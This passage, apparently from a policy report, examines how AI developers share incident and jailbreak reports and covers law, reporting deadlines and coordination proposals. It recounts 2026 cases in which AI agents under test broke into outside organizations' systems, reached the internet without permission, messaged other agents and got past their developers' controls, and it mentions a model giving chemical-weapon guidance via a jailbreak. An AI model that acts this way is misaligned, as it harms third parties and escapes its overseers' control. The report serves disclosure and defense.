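The purpose test could be difficult to meet for adversarial distillation, which the bill covers when it involves certain foreign countries and seriously threatens national security. Warnings about distillation also protect a developer's revenue, so the developer would have to prove that protecting revenue was an insubstantial part of its purpose. The test makes the exemption harder to abuse, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against sharing these warnings.

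### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main US law protecting companies that share cyber threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite the shared acronym. The Act lets companies share certain information with one another and the government, and protects them from liability, including under antitrust law. The fact sheet for CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) lists further protections. For example, the public can't obtain the information through freedom of information requests, and regulators can't use it for enforcement.

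The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was originally due to expire on September 30, 2025. Congress let it lapse twice within five months, according to Michaels, Egan and Daniel in *America's AI cyber defense gap needs Congress to act*. Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026), and later to December 11, 2026.

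The Act was therefore still in force in early December, but it was due to expire within days. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a temporary funding bill lasting until late March. Congress has renewed the Act through such bills before and could do so again, but the talks had not concluded.

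A longer renewal has wide support. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that the House's annual defense bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long-term extension. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants the extension to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

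The 35 business associations behind the campaign for renewal argue that fast sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Companies that already share may keep doing so during a short lapse, while lawyers may advise newcomers to wait. AI channels are mostly new, so the uncertainty could affect them more.

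Even a permanent extension would leave many AI reports unprotected, because the Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures." Under the U.S. Code (2020), indicators include information needed to describe a security vulnerability or "a method of defeating a security control." This definition could cover a jailbreak if a model's safeguards count as a security control, but that term usually means a measure that protects a computer system or its data.

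The Act defines a cybersecurity threat in similar terms, as an action that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm an information system or the information in it. The definition excludes any action that only violates a consumer term of service (U.S. Code, 2021). Someone who persuades a chatbot to break its rules may have violated only the chatbot's terms of service.

The table applies these definitions to some typical reports. The answers are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree.

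| Report | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses used in an AI-run cyberattack | Yes | They help identify an attack on computer systems |
| A jailbreak that exposes other users' data | Probably | It defeats a control that protects information |
| An agent that broke into another company's network | Probably, at least the technical details | The break-in harmed a computer system, though no person directed it |
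| A jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons | Doubtful | It doesn't harm a computer system |
| A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test | Probably not | Nobody attacked anything |
| A model that can help design a biological weapon | No | A capability is neither an attack nor a security flaw |

CISA confirms that the Act covers AI-related information only if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. CISA's playbook excludes AI safety topics, such as risks to human life and health. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add subjects such as distillation.

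The Act thus gives the clearest protection to ordinary cyber indicators, which companies already exchange in large numbers. It gives the least to reports about biological capabilities and unexpected model behavior, which companies have more reason to withhold. The Schiff–Banks bill would cover many of those reports but would protect companies only from antitrust claims. A customer harmed by a flaw could still sue and use the company's own report as evidence.

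### When a shared report creates a legal duty

An upcoming US rule on cyber incidents shows why the Frontier Model Forum doesn't want sharing to trigger a duty to report. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027.

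The 72-hour reporting period begins when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. If a developer tells other developers about a break-in on Monday, it can't easily claim that it didn't believe this until Friday. Its lawyers may want to delay the warning until they have decided whether the rule applies, even though the warning doesn't create the duty to report.

Protecting shared information can also shield companies from accountability. A company could report an embarrassing failure through a confidential channel and then claim that regulators may not use the information. It could also cite its membership as evidence of responsible behavior without having shared anything useful. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how members implement and use the Forum's agreement. Outsiders still can't tell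 whether any member withholds its own failures.

A law could meet much of this objection by barring regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its warning to other developers, while letting them act on the same facts if they learn them from logs, victims or employees. Sharing the warning would not create a duty to report the event or remove an existing one. Companies would still take some risk by sharing, because a regulator that heard a rumor of the warning would know where to look.

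### How companies kept their promises to the White House

Companies can also promise publicly to share information. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about AI risks with other companies and governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on 30 indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, using only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed about 76% of the time, and settled disagreements with their colleagues.

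Four indicators concerned information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies met the first indicator because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. The researchers found no clear evidence that the consortium's members exchanged information about risks, so they didn't credit companies with doing so just for being members. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the government indicator, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

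The results fit the selection problem, since every company took the easy step and few showed that they had taken the harder one. But the scores measure what companies published, not what they shared. A company that privately warned the government every week would have scored zero on that indicator if it never mentioned the warnings publicly. The evidence also predates the Forum's March 2025 sharing agreement. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they did to fulfill a commitment six months after making it. For information sharing, such a report could give totals by type and severity without revealing any finding.

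### Remedies for each obstacle

Since companies withhold reports for different reasons, no single protection will persuade them to share. Each of the following remedies addresses a particular obstacle.

| Remedy | Obstacle it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymized submission | Embarrassment and lost customers | In a small group, the details can identify the sender |
| Trusted intermediary | Exposing secrets or hazardous details to competitors | It can leak, and courts may demand its records |
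| Limits on use | Competitors exploiting a disclosure | Violations are hard to detect |
| Immunity for prompt reports | Fines and other penalties | It works only if silence is risky |
| Reciprocity rules | Free riding | Members can meet them with trivial reports |

Anonymity works well for NASA's aviation reports because there are hundreds of thousands of possible senders, but the Frontier Model Forum's agreement has only six members. If only two of them have a product like the one in the report, a recipient has a 50% chance of guessing who sent it. Removing enough detail to hide the sender may also remove what engineers need to reproduce the problem.

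An intermediary can learn who sent a report, ask questions and check the evidence, then give other members only what they need to fix the problem. It could also combine similar reports from several companies, so that none appears to be the only one with the problem. To protect senders from lawsuits, it could delete their names once it has finished asking questions, as NASA does, and keep only a note of which reports came from independent sources.

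The Forum limits how shared information may be used, which addresses the fear that a competitor will profit from a disclosure. Schiff and Banks would strengthen such limits by denying the antitrust exemption to recipients that lack reasonable internal controls. A company could meet that condition by restricting reports to its safeguards team and recording who opened them. An auditor could check these controls, but they can't stop an engineer from remembering a useful idea after moving to another team.

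Immunity for prompt reports can make reporting a better choice than waiting to be caught. Suppose a company learns that its agent broke into someone else's system. If outsiders find out, the company will lose 85 in penalties and 15 in embarrassment and legal fees. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss from staying silent is 20. The loss from reporting is 100 without immunity and 15 with it, so the company is better off reporting only if it gets immunity.

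If the chance of discovery were 10%, the expected cost of silence would be 10 and the company would keep quiet despite the immunity. The policy therefore needs independent researchers, auditors or employees who might reveal the failure. It also needs exceptions, or companies could use it to escape responsibility for recklessness. US aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days, but not if the violation was deliberate or criminal, or led to an accident.

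In November 2026, members of President Trump's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. They also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The two plans could conflict if a company that both operates infrastructure and develops AI has immunity under one but faces a penalty under the other.

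Reciprocity rules require members to contribute in order to keep access, which addresses the free riding in the two-firm model. A simple quota would make the selection problem worse, because a member could meet it by reporting minor jailbreaks. The channel could instead give credit for reports that led another member to change something. But a member with nothing serious to report would then lose access through no fault of its own.

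Another option is to ask every member the same questions each quarter, such as whether any of its agents left a test environment or whether a new model crossed a danger threshold. Members with nothing to report would answer no and keep their access. To conceal an event, a member would have to lie in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing.

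## How fast warnings travelled in 2026

A company willing to report its own failure may still do so too late to help. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing broke into the systems of outside organizations, and some of those organizations learned of it only months later. The dates show how much of the delay a better channel could have removed.

### Four intervals between an incident and a warning

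The time from an incident to a general warning has four parts:

1. **Event to detection** ends when the developer's staff or monitoring software first notice something unusual.
2. **Detection to understanding** ends when the staff know roughly what happened and whom it affected.
3. **Understanding to notification** ends when the developer tells the organizations it harmed.
4. **Notification to wider warning** ends when others who could face the same problem, such as competing developers, hear about it.

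A sharing channel shortens the fourth interval most directly, because it gives the developer a ready list of recipients. It can shorten the third if members keep their contact details current and agree in advance when to notify. It can also shorten the second by letting two organizations compare what they have seen.

An information-sharing channel cannot make a developer read its own logs, so it cannot help the first company that has a problem notice it sooner. But that company's warning can prompt other companies to search their records.

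### Four cases from 2026

The first table gives the dates in four cases. "Unknown" marks a date that the company doesn't appear to have published.

| Case | Event | Detected | Understood | Those harmed told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Unknown | September 10 | September 24 |
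| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | July 23 | July 24 | July 27 (two of three reached) | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | End of July | Unknown | Unknown | September 18 |

The second table gives the lags in days. It combines the second and third intervals because two of the companies haven't said when they understood what had happened. The table gives a range where only the month of an event is public.

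| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling those harmed | Telling those harmed to telling the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | up to 55 | at least 29 | 14 | 98 |
| Anthropic (earliest incident) | 84–113 | 4 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Gemini | about 61–91 | Unknown | Unknown | about 110–140 |

In every case, the longest interval with a known length was the first, which a channel can do least to shorten. The Hugging Face total is short partly because Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on July 16. Hugging Face learned who was responsible from OpenAI's notice, but already knew that someone had broken in.

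### Where the time went

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, six of which had affected real organizations. Nobody had examined the records closely before the search, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

Random checks would probably have missed the problem. Someone who read 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one of the six. The search found all three incidents within two days because staff knew what to look for. Anthropic says monitoring the tests in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

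The Gemini case began the same way. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for several developers, told Google at the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google says it made sure the companies knew, but it saw no need to tell the public because its model had not damaged them. It confirmed the events only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

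OpenAI staff saw several signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face but did not understand them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

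After another alert on July 5, OpenAI's responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize how significant the agents' communication was. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

If detection means the first sign someone noticed, OpenAI detected the problem about six weeks before the attack and took almost eight weeks to understand it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. It is now writing rules on which agent behaviors staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify outsiders. However, the explanation for the missed alerts comes from OpenAI itself. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently,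 but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The two companies worked out the connection by comparing records. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It contacted Hugging Face again on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had already found that name by July 17, a routine for exchanging such details could have saved three days.

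OpenAI's records of the Medicare break-in went unread for almost two months, and OpenAI then waited about four more weeks to report it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which used documents released by the Australian government, OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10.

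OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) recounts.

The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. OpenAI had sent it to a public tip inbox that the agency checked once a day, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

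Services Australia rated the impact as low, which seems reasonable because neither it nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia already had a 24-hour security center, so an agreed contact there could have saved a day or more at the start.

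OpenAI knew about another incident and chose not to disclose it. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

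These delays need different remedies. Better monitoring helps with unread records, and clear escalation rules help with alerts that staff misjudge. Neither helps when a company understands an incident but keeps it to itself, so a deadline or a duty to notify may be necessary in those cases.

### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 led at least one competitor to search its own records. Anthropic says it started its review in response. It began reading transcripts two days later and told Irregular about its findings on July 27.

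*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Irregular then told all the affected developers about the problem in late July. The Irish Times links the warning Google received to the Hugging Face news, though Anthropic's findings may also have prompted it. Meta has also disclosed a case connected with Irregular's tests.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI also widened its own search after the Hugging Face attack and found the Medicare break-in that way. Within a few weeks of one announcement, three developers had learned of break-ins from April, May and June.

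Irregular served as an informal channel between competitors. It worked for several developers, so it could tell that they might share a problem and knew whom to contact. A formal channel could include testing companies and other common suppliers, because each may see a problem at one developer that several others have without knowing it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its search. No public evidence shows that members exchanged a private warning before then. If OpenAI had warned the others on July 6, after finding the compromised system, Anthropic could have started searching 17 days earlier. If the warning had come in late May, it could have started about two months earlier.

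OpenAI's staff would have struggled to write a full warning in May because they hadn't understood what they were seeing. But a short message would have been enough to start a search if it had said that agents under test were reaching the internet without permission and suggested that others check for the same thing. Companies rarely have to report precursors like this and may not think them worth sharing.

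But companies can't search their records after every vague warning. Anthropic reviewed a large number of runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day. It probably wouldn't do that for 50 warnings like that a month. A first search can also miss incidents. Anthropic later reported a fourth, though it isn't clear from ETV Bharat's account whether the July review should have found it.

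### Which incidents the laws would have covered

A legal deadline can shorten the time between understanding an incident and reporting it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents to an authority.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
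| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents," which include deaths or injuries from loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours |

The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay," and the voluntary Code of Practice specifies how many days that means. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of these incidents.

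The next table gives estimates of whether each set of rules would cover each case and, where it plausibly would, when the first report would have been due. Regulators could read the definitions differently.

| Case | European Union | California | New York, had it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably; July 25 | Arguably; August 4 | Arguably; July 23 |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |
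| Anthropic's three organizations | Possibly; July 29 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Gemini's three companies | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |
| German wiki | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |

The Hugging Face attack was a serious breach of a company's systems, so it fits the European category best. A lawyer could still dispute this, because an internal prototype carried out most of the attack and the AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part.

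In California, whether the incidents are covered depends mainly on the deception category. The other categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none of the incidents is known to have caused any of these. The deception category applies when a model, outside a test designed to elicit this, deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got past its controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI. Anthropic's models mostly believed that the real systems were part of their exercise, so it is hard to say they deceived Anthropic.

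The German wiki incident shows a similar gap in the European rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI signed the Code, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident fits neither category cleanly.

OpenAI could have met all three deadlines in the Hugging Face case, since it told the public one day after making the connection. But if a regulator had considered the Medicare case serious, a European report would have been due on August 17, which was 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

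Much of the delay would have remained even under strict enforcement. The deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or learns of its model's role, so they don't shorten the time that records go unread. Developers also report to an authority, which would still have to warn the organization whose systems the agent entered or make the developer do so.

A simpler trigger would cover more of these cases. A law could require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorized access to an outside organization's system, whatever the damage. That would include all four cases in the tables of dates and leave out most odd behavior during tests, which could otherwise produce many reports. Minor break-ins would need only a short report.

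### A short first notice and a full report later

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about rushed reports is a good argument against asking for a full analysis within days, but not against a short deadline for a notice that leaves the cause blank.

The usual solution is staged reporting, in which a company sends a brief first notice, then updates, then a full report. Under the European Code, for example, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks after the first report until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

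Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how useful an incomplete notice can be. On July 16 Hugging Face said that it didn't know who had attacked it or which model the attacker had used, and that it was still assessing whether the break-in had affected customers' data. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which they could do without knowing who was responsible.

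Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on July 27 and later corrected it. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the corrections concerned how long the attack lasted, which data it involved and what part third parties played. The reconstruction contained these errors despite eleven more days of work than the first notice, which had less room for error because it made fewer claims.

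OpenAI released its account of the same incident in stages. OpenAI (2026) called its July 21 announcement preliminary, and added a week later that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services in the incident. The full technical report followed on August 26, 36 days after the announcement. If OpenAI had said nothing until the full report, Anthropic might have started its own search more than a month later than it did.

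Waiting can still make sense when an investigation will be short. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that its agent broke into an organization's system. Each day that the organization doesn't know costs it h if the break-in is real. An early notice costs c, which covers the organization's time and the trouble of correcting mistakes. If the investigation will take D days, the developer should send the notice now if

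p × h × D > c.

Suppose h is 0.5 and c is 2. If the investigation will take 29 days, the developer should notify as soon as p is above about 14%. If it will take 3 days, the developer should not notify early even if p is 100%, because the loss from a three-day delay is at most 1.5, which is less than c. On this reasoning, a longer investigation strengthens the case for early notice, so Anthropic's three-day wait between finding its incidents and notifying the organizations is easier to defend than OpenAI's wait of at least 29 days.

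Early notice also lets the harmed organization help investigate, an advantage the calculation leaves out. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal within five days of OpenAI's email. Hugging Face had the evidence that tied OpenAI's agents to the attack.

Staged reporting also has drawbacks. Each incident produces several reports, and some first notices will be false alarms. An early public notice could also direct attackers to an unfixed flaw. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. That is understandable while the agency is repairing its systems, but an open-ended veto would let an embarrassed organization keep other possible victims uninformed.

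A developer could reduce these problems by sending the first notice privately to the harmed organization while telling other developers what kind of failure to look for, without naming the organization. A public account could follow once the organization had fixed the flaw, or after a set period if it had not. The first notice only needs to cover which system the incident affected, when it happened, whether it is continuing, what the recipient should do now and when to expect an update.

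On September 16 OpenAI adopted its own public reporting targets. According to an email among the Australian documents, it said it would publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Kanchwala explains in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that complex cases follow a slower track, though OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice before it finishes investigating.

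Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, which would be much faster than before. OpenAI published six incidents alongside the new targets, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of May 25, July 9 and August 9 for some of them, so they became public 114, 69 and 38 days after discovery. The improvement depends on when the count begins. If it starts only after senior staff have decided that an incident is ready for disclosure, OpenAI could meet its target and still publish months after the discovery.

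## How separate channels can support one another

Channels support one another when information from one changes what people using another look for or do. Anthropic found its models' break-ins in July because OpenAI had announced one of its own. Similarly, if developers hear of a new jailbreak through an industry forum, they can search their records for accounts that have used it. If they find any, the health sector's ISAC can tell hospitals what those accounts were trying to do. A hospital that then discovers an intruder can report back, which gives the developers a reason to fix the jailbreak sooner.

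Duplication, by contrast, means that two channels carry the same report to the same people. It can be useful as a backup. If each channel independently fails to deliver one urgent report in 10, both will fail only one time in 100. But when both copies arrive, the second adds no information, and the recipient may mistake it for independent confirmation.

Channels can also reinforce one another without a central hub that receives and distributes every report. Two separate bodies can do this if each knows what information the other needs and whom to call. A hub that stores reports but rarely sends any out does not strengthen the other channels.

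The US telecommunications industry now has two channels for sharing information. Eight companies, including AT&T and Verizon, founded a new ISAC in May 2026, according to T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). An older center, which dates from 1984, also includes government agencies. The two could complement each other, because the companies may speak more freely among themselves, while the older center can reach the agencies. But if the companies stop using the older center, the agencies will hear less than before. T-Mobile's announcement doesn't describe how the two centers will exchange reports.

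### The parts that connect channels

A common identifier lets separate channels recognize reports of the same problem. Security teams use CVE numbers for this purpose with publicly known software flaws. If three channels hold 40, 30 and 20 jailbreak reports without shared identifiers, nobody can tell whether they describe 40 different jailbreaks or 90. Jailbreaks are harder to number than software flaws because a small change can produce a new variant. One identifier should probably cover all the variants that the same fix would stop.

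Channels also need common severity terms, or a way to translate between scales. A body that passes on a jailbreak report should include the score for each component as well as the final rating, so that a recipient using another scale can work out its own rating.

Channels can pass reports on faster if the sender agrees to the sharing rules when submitting a report. Otherwise each body has to ask the sender for permission, and a request sent on Friday evening may wait until Monday. A channel could set a default, such as waiting 24 hours and then sending other developers a summary that omits the method, unless the sender objects.

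If a single submission reaches several recipients, the sender doesn't have to find and fill in a form for each one. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released a tool for this called FLARE-AI (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). It sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated software fixes between researchers and companies since 1988. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to take part. A shared form should let senders decide what each recipient sees, because telling a regulator can have legal consequences that warning another developer doesn't.

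Each body also needs a designated contact. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites an industry source who said that job cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The contact should be a role rather than a named person, since a list of individuals goes out of date when people leave. The role should have a deputy and a phone number that someone answers at night.

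Senders can also use feedback to decide what to look for next. If an ISAC replies that attackers used a jailbreak mainly against small hospitals, the developer can search its records for other users interested in small hospitals.

Joint exercises test all of these parts together. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulating events such as the theft of a model to find gaps in response plans and clarify who can make disruptive decisions. Organizers could also send a harmless test report through the system and record when it reached each body. If the report reached developers in two hours but took nine days to reach a ministry, the organizers would know to repair the connection to the ministry.

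### A jailbreak that works on several companies' models

In this invented case, an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models and for many kinds of harmful request. The researcher reports it once, to an independent coordinator of the kind Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The coordinator checks the researcher's identity, confirms that the jailbreak works, gives it an identifier and rates its severity. The coordinator then tells others in stages.

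| Time | Who hears | What they receive | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The coordinator | The full method and test records | A few vetted staff may see them |
| Day 1 | Safeguards teams at all four companies | The full method, test records and a contact for questions | For testing and repairs only |
| Day 1 | A government testing body | The severity rating and affected models, plus the method if it wants to check the finding | No publication during the embargo |
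| Day 3 | Other frontier developers | A safe test for the same weakness | For testing and repairs only |
| Day 10 | ISACs, if attackers have used the jailbreak | Signs of misuse and steps that members can take | Member organizations only |
| Day 60, or earlier if all four have fixed it | The public and incident databases | A general account that credits the researcher, without working prompts or harmful answers | None |

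The coordinator tells all four companies at once because attackers could otherwise learn of the jailbreak from one company's fix and try it on the other three. Nobody publishes the finding during the embargo. Other developers receive less detail because nobody has shown that the jailbreak works on their models. If the safe test shows that one of these developers' models is also vulnerable, that developer's safeguards team can get the full method.

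Suppose that on day 4 one company finds an account that had been using the jailbreak for two weeks. The company tells the coordinator, which raises the urgency and sends the other three companies a description of what to search for. The government body adds the jailbreak to its tests of unreleased models and finds that it works on one of them, so the developer can fix that model before release. The original report alone would not have led any of these bodies to take these steps.

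The length of the embargo is hard to choose. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right, 60 days may be too short for some fixes. The coordinator could grant one extension for a stated reason, but an embargo without an end date would let a slow company suppress the finding. No embargo can protect copies of open-weight models already downloaded, so the public account must stay general even after the embargo ends.

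### Where the report could stall today

A researcher with such a finding today would struggle to get past the first step. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the researcher must first gain admission to a reward program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

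The alternatives are poor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting, which lets a user mark an answer as unsafe but doesn't confirm that anyone has received the complaint. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This was the address the company told researchers to use, though one case doesn't show how xAI treats other reports.

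Even if the first company accepts the report, the other three may not hear of it. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even those it has fixed, outside the program without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has signed either agreement may warn another affected company. The jailbreaks that affect the most companies could therefore be the hardest to pass on.

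The researcher also takes a legal risk, since testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's usage rules. The developer may worry that creating a record could later help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies an incentive not to acknowledge reports, though they don't show that any company has done so for this reason.

Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids many of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the program covers only one model and one kind of harm. Anthropic created it after the government forced Fable 5 offline, which suggests outside pressure can change a company's policy quickly.

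Non-disclosure agreements serve a purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak too early could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep them for prompts and harmful answers, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and notify governments and other affected companies at any time. They also want developers to publish how they judge severity and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both test AI models and would benefit from easier disclosure, but the changes they propose are modest. Letting researchers notify other affected companies would remove the worst obstacle in the invented case without creating a new institution.

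A coordinator would take longer to establish, and its funding could bias it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers fund the rewards it pays to researchers. If developers also paid its staff, they might be able to influence its severity ratings. It should therefore publish how many jailbreaks have been reported to each company and how long the company took to fix them, so that outsiders can notice favoritism.

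### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a different central body, an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it with two other federal offices, and it would spread warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. As Cybersecurity Dive notes, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

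Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft memo with several options was still going through the federal agencies, and he gave no launch date. He wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group." According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he also wanted to avoid copying what private companies already had. No launch appears to have been publicly announced since.

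IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, argued against creating the new center. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, exchange information through a national council, and know how a given threat affects their own industries. The government could already send any warnings it has about AI through them. IT-ISAC might lose members or influence to a new center, but its argument is convincing for organizations defending themselves against AI-assisted attacks, because a hospital, for example, gains little from joining a second center that sends it the same warning.

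The argument is weaker for the companies that build frontier models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) criticizes the administration's plan for focusing on sectors that use AI and leaving out frontier developers. It calls for developers, data center operators and security agencies to exchange information. An agency might tell a developer which foreign group is trying to break into the developer's systems, and the developer might report an attempt to tamper with its training data.

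They also point out that existing antitrust protections may not cover reports of attacks on the training process, and they want the Department of Homeland Security to establish a safe harbor for sharing such reports. But only Congress could protect companies from private and state antitrust suits. The future of the 2015 information-sharing law is also uncertain. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan*, published before the law first lapsed, warned that losing it would make an AI-ISAC harder to establish.

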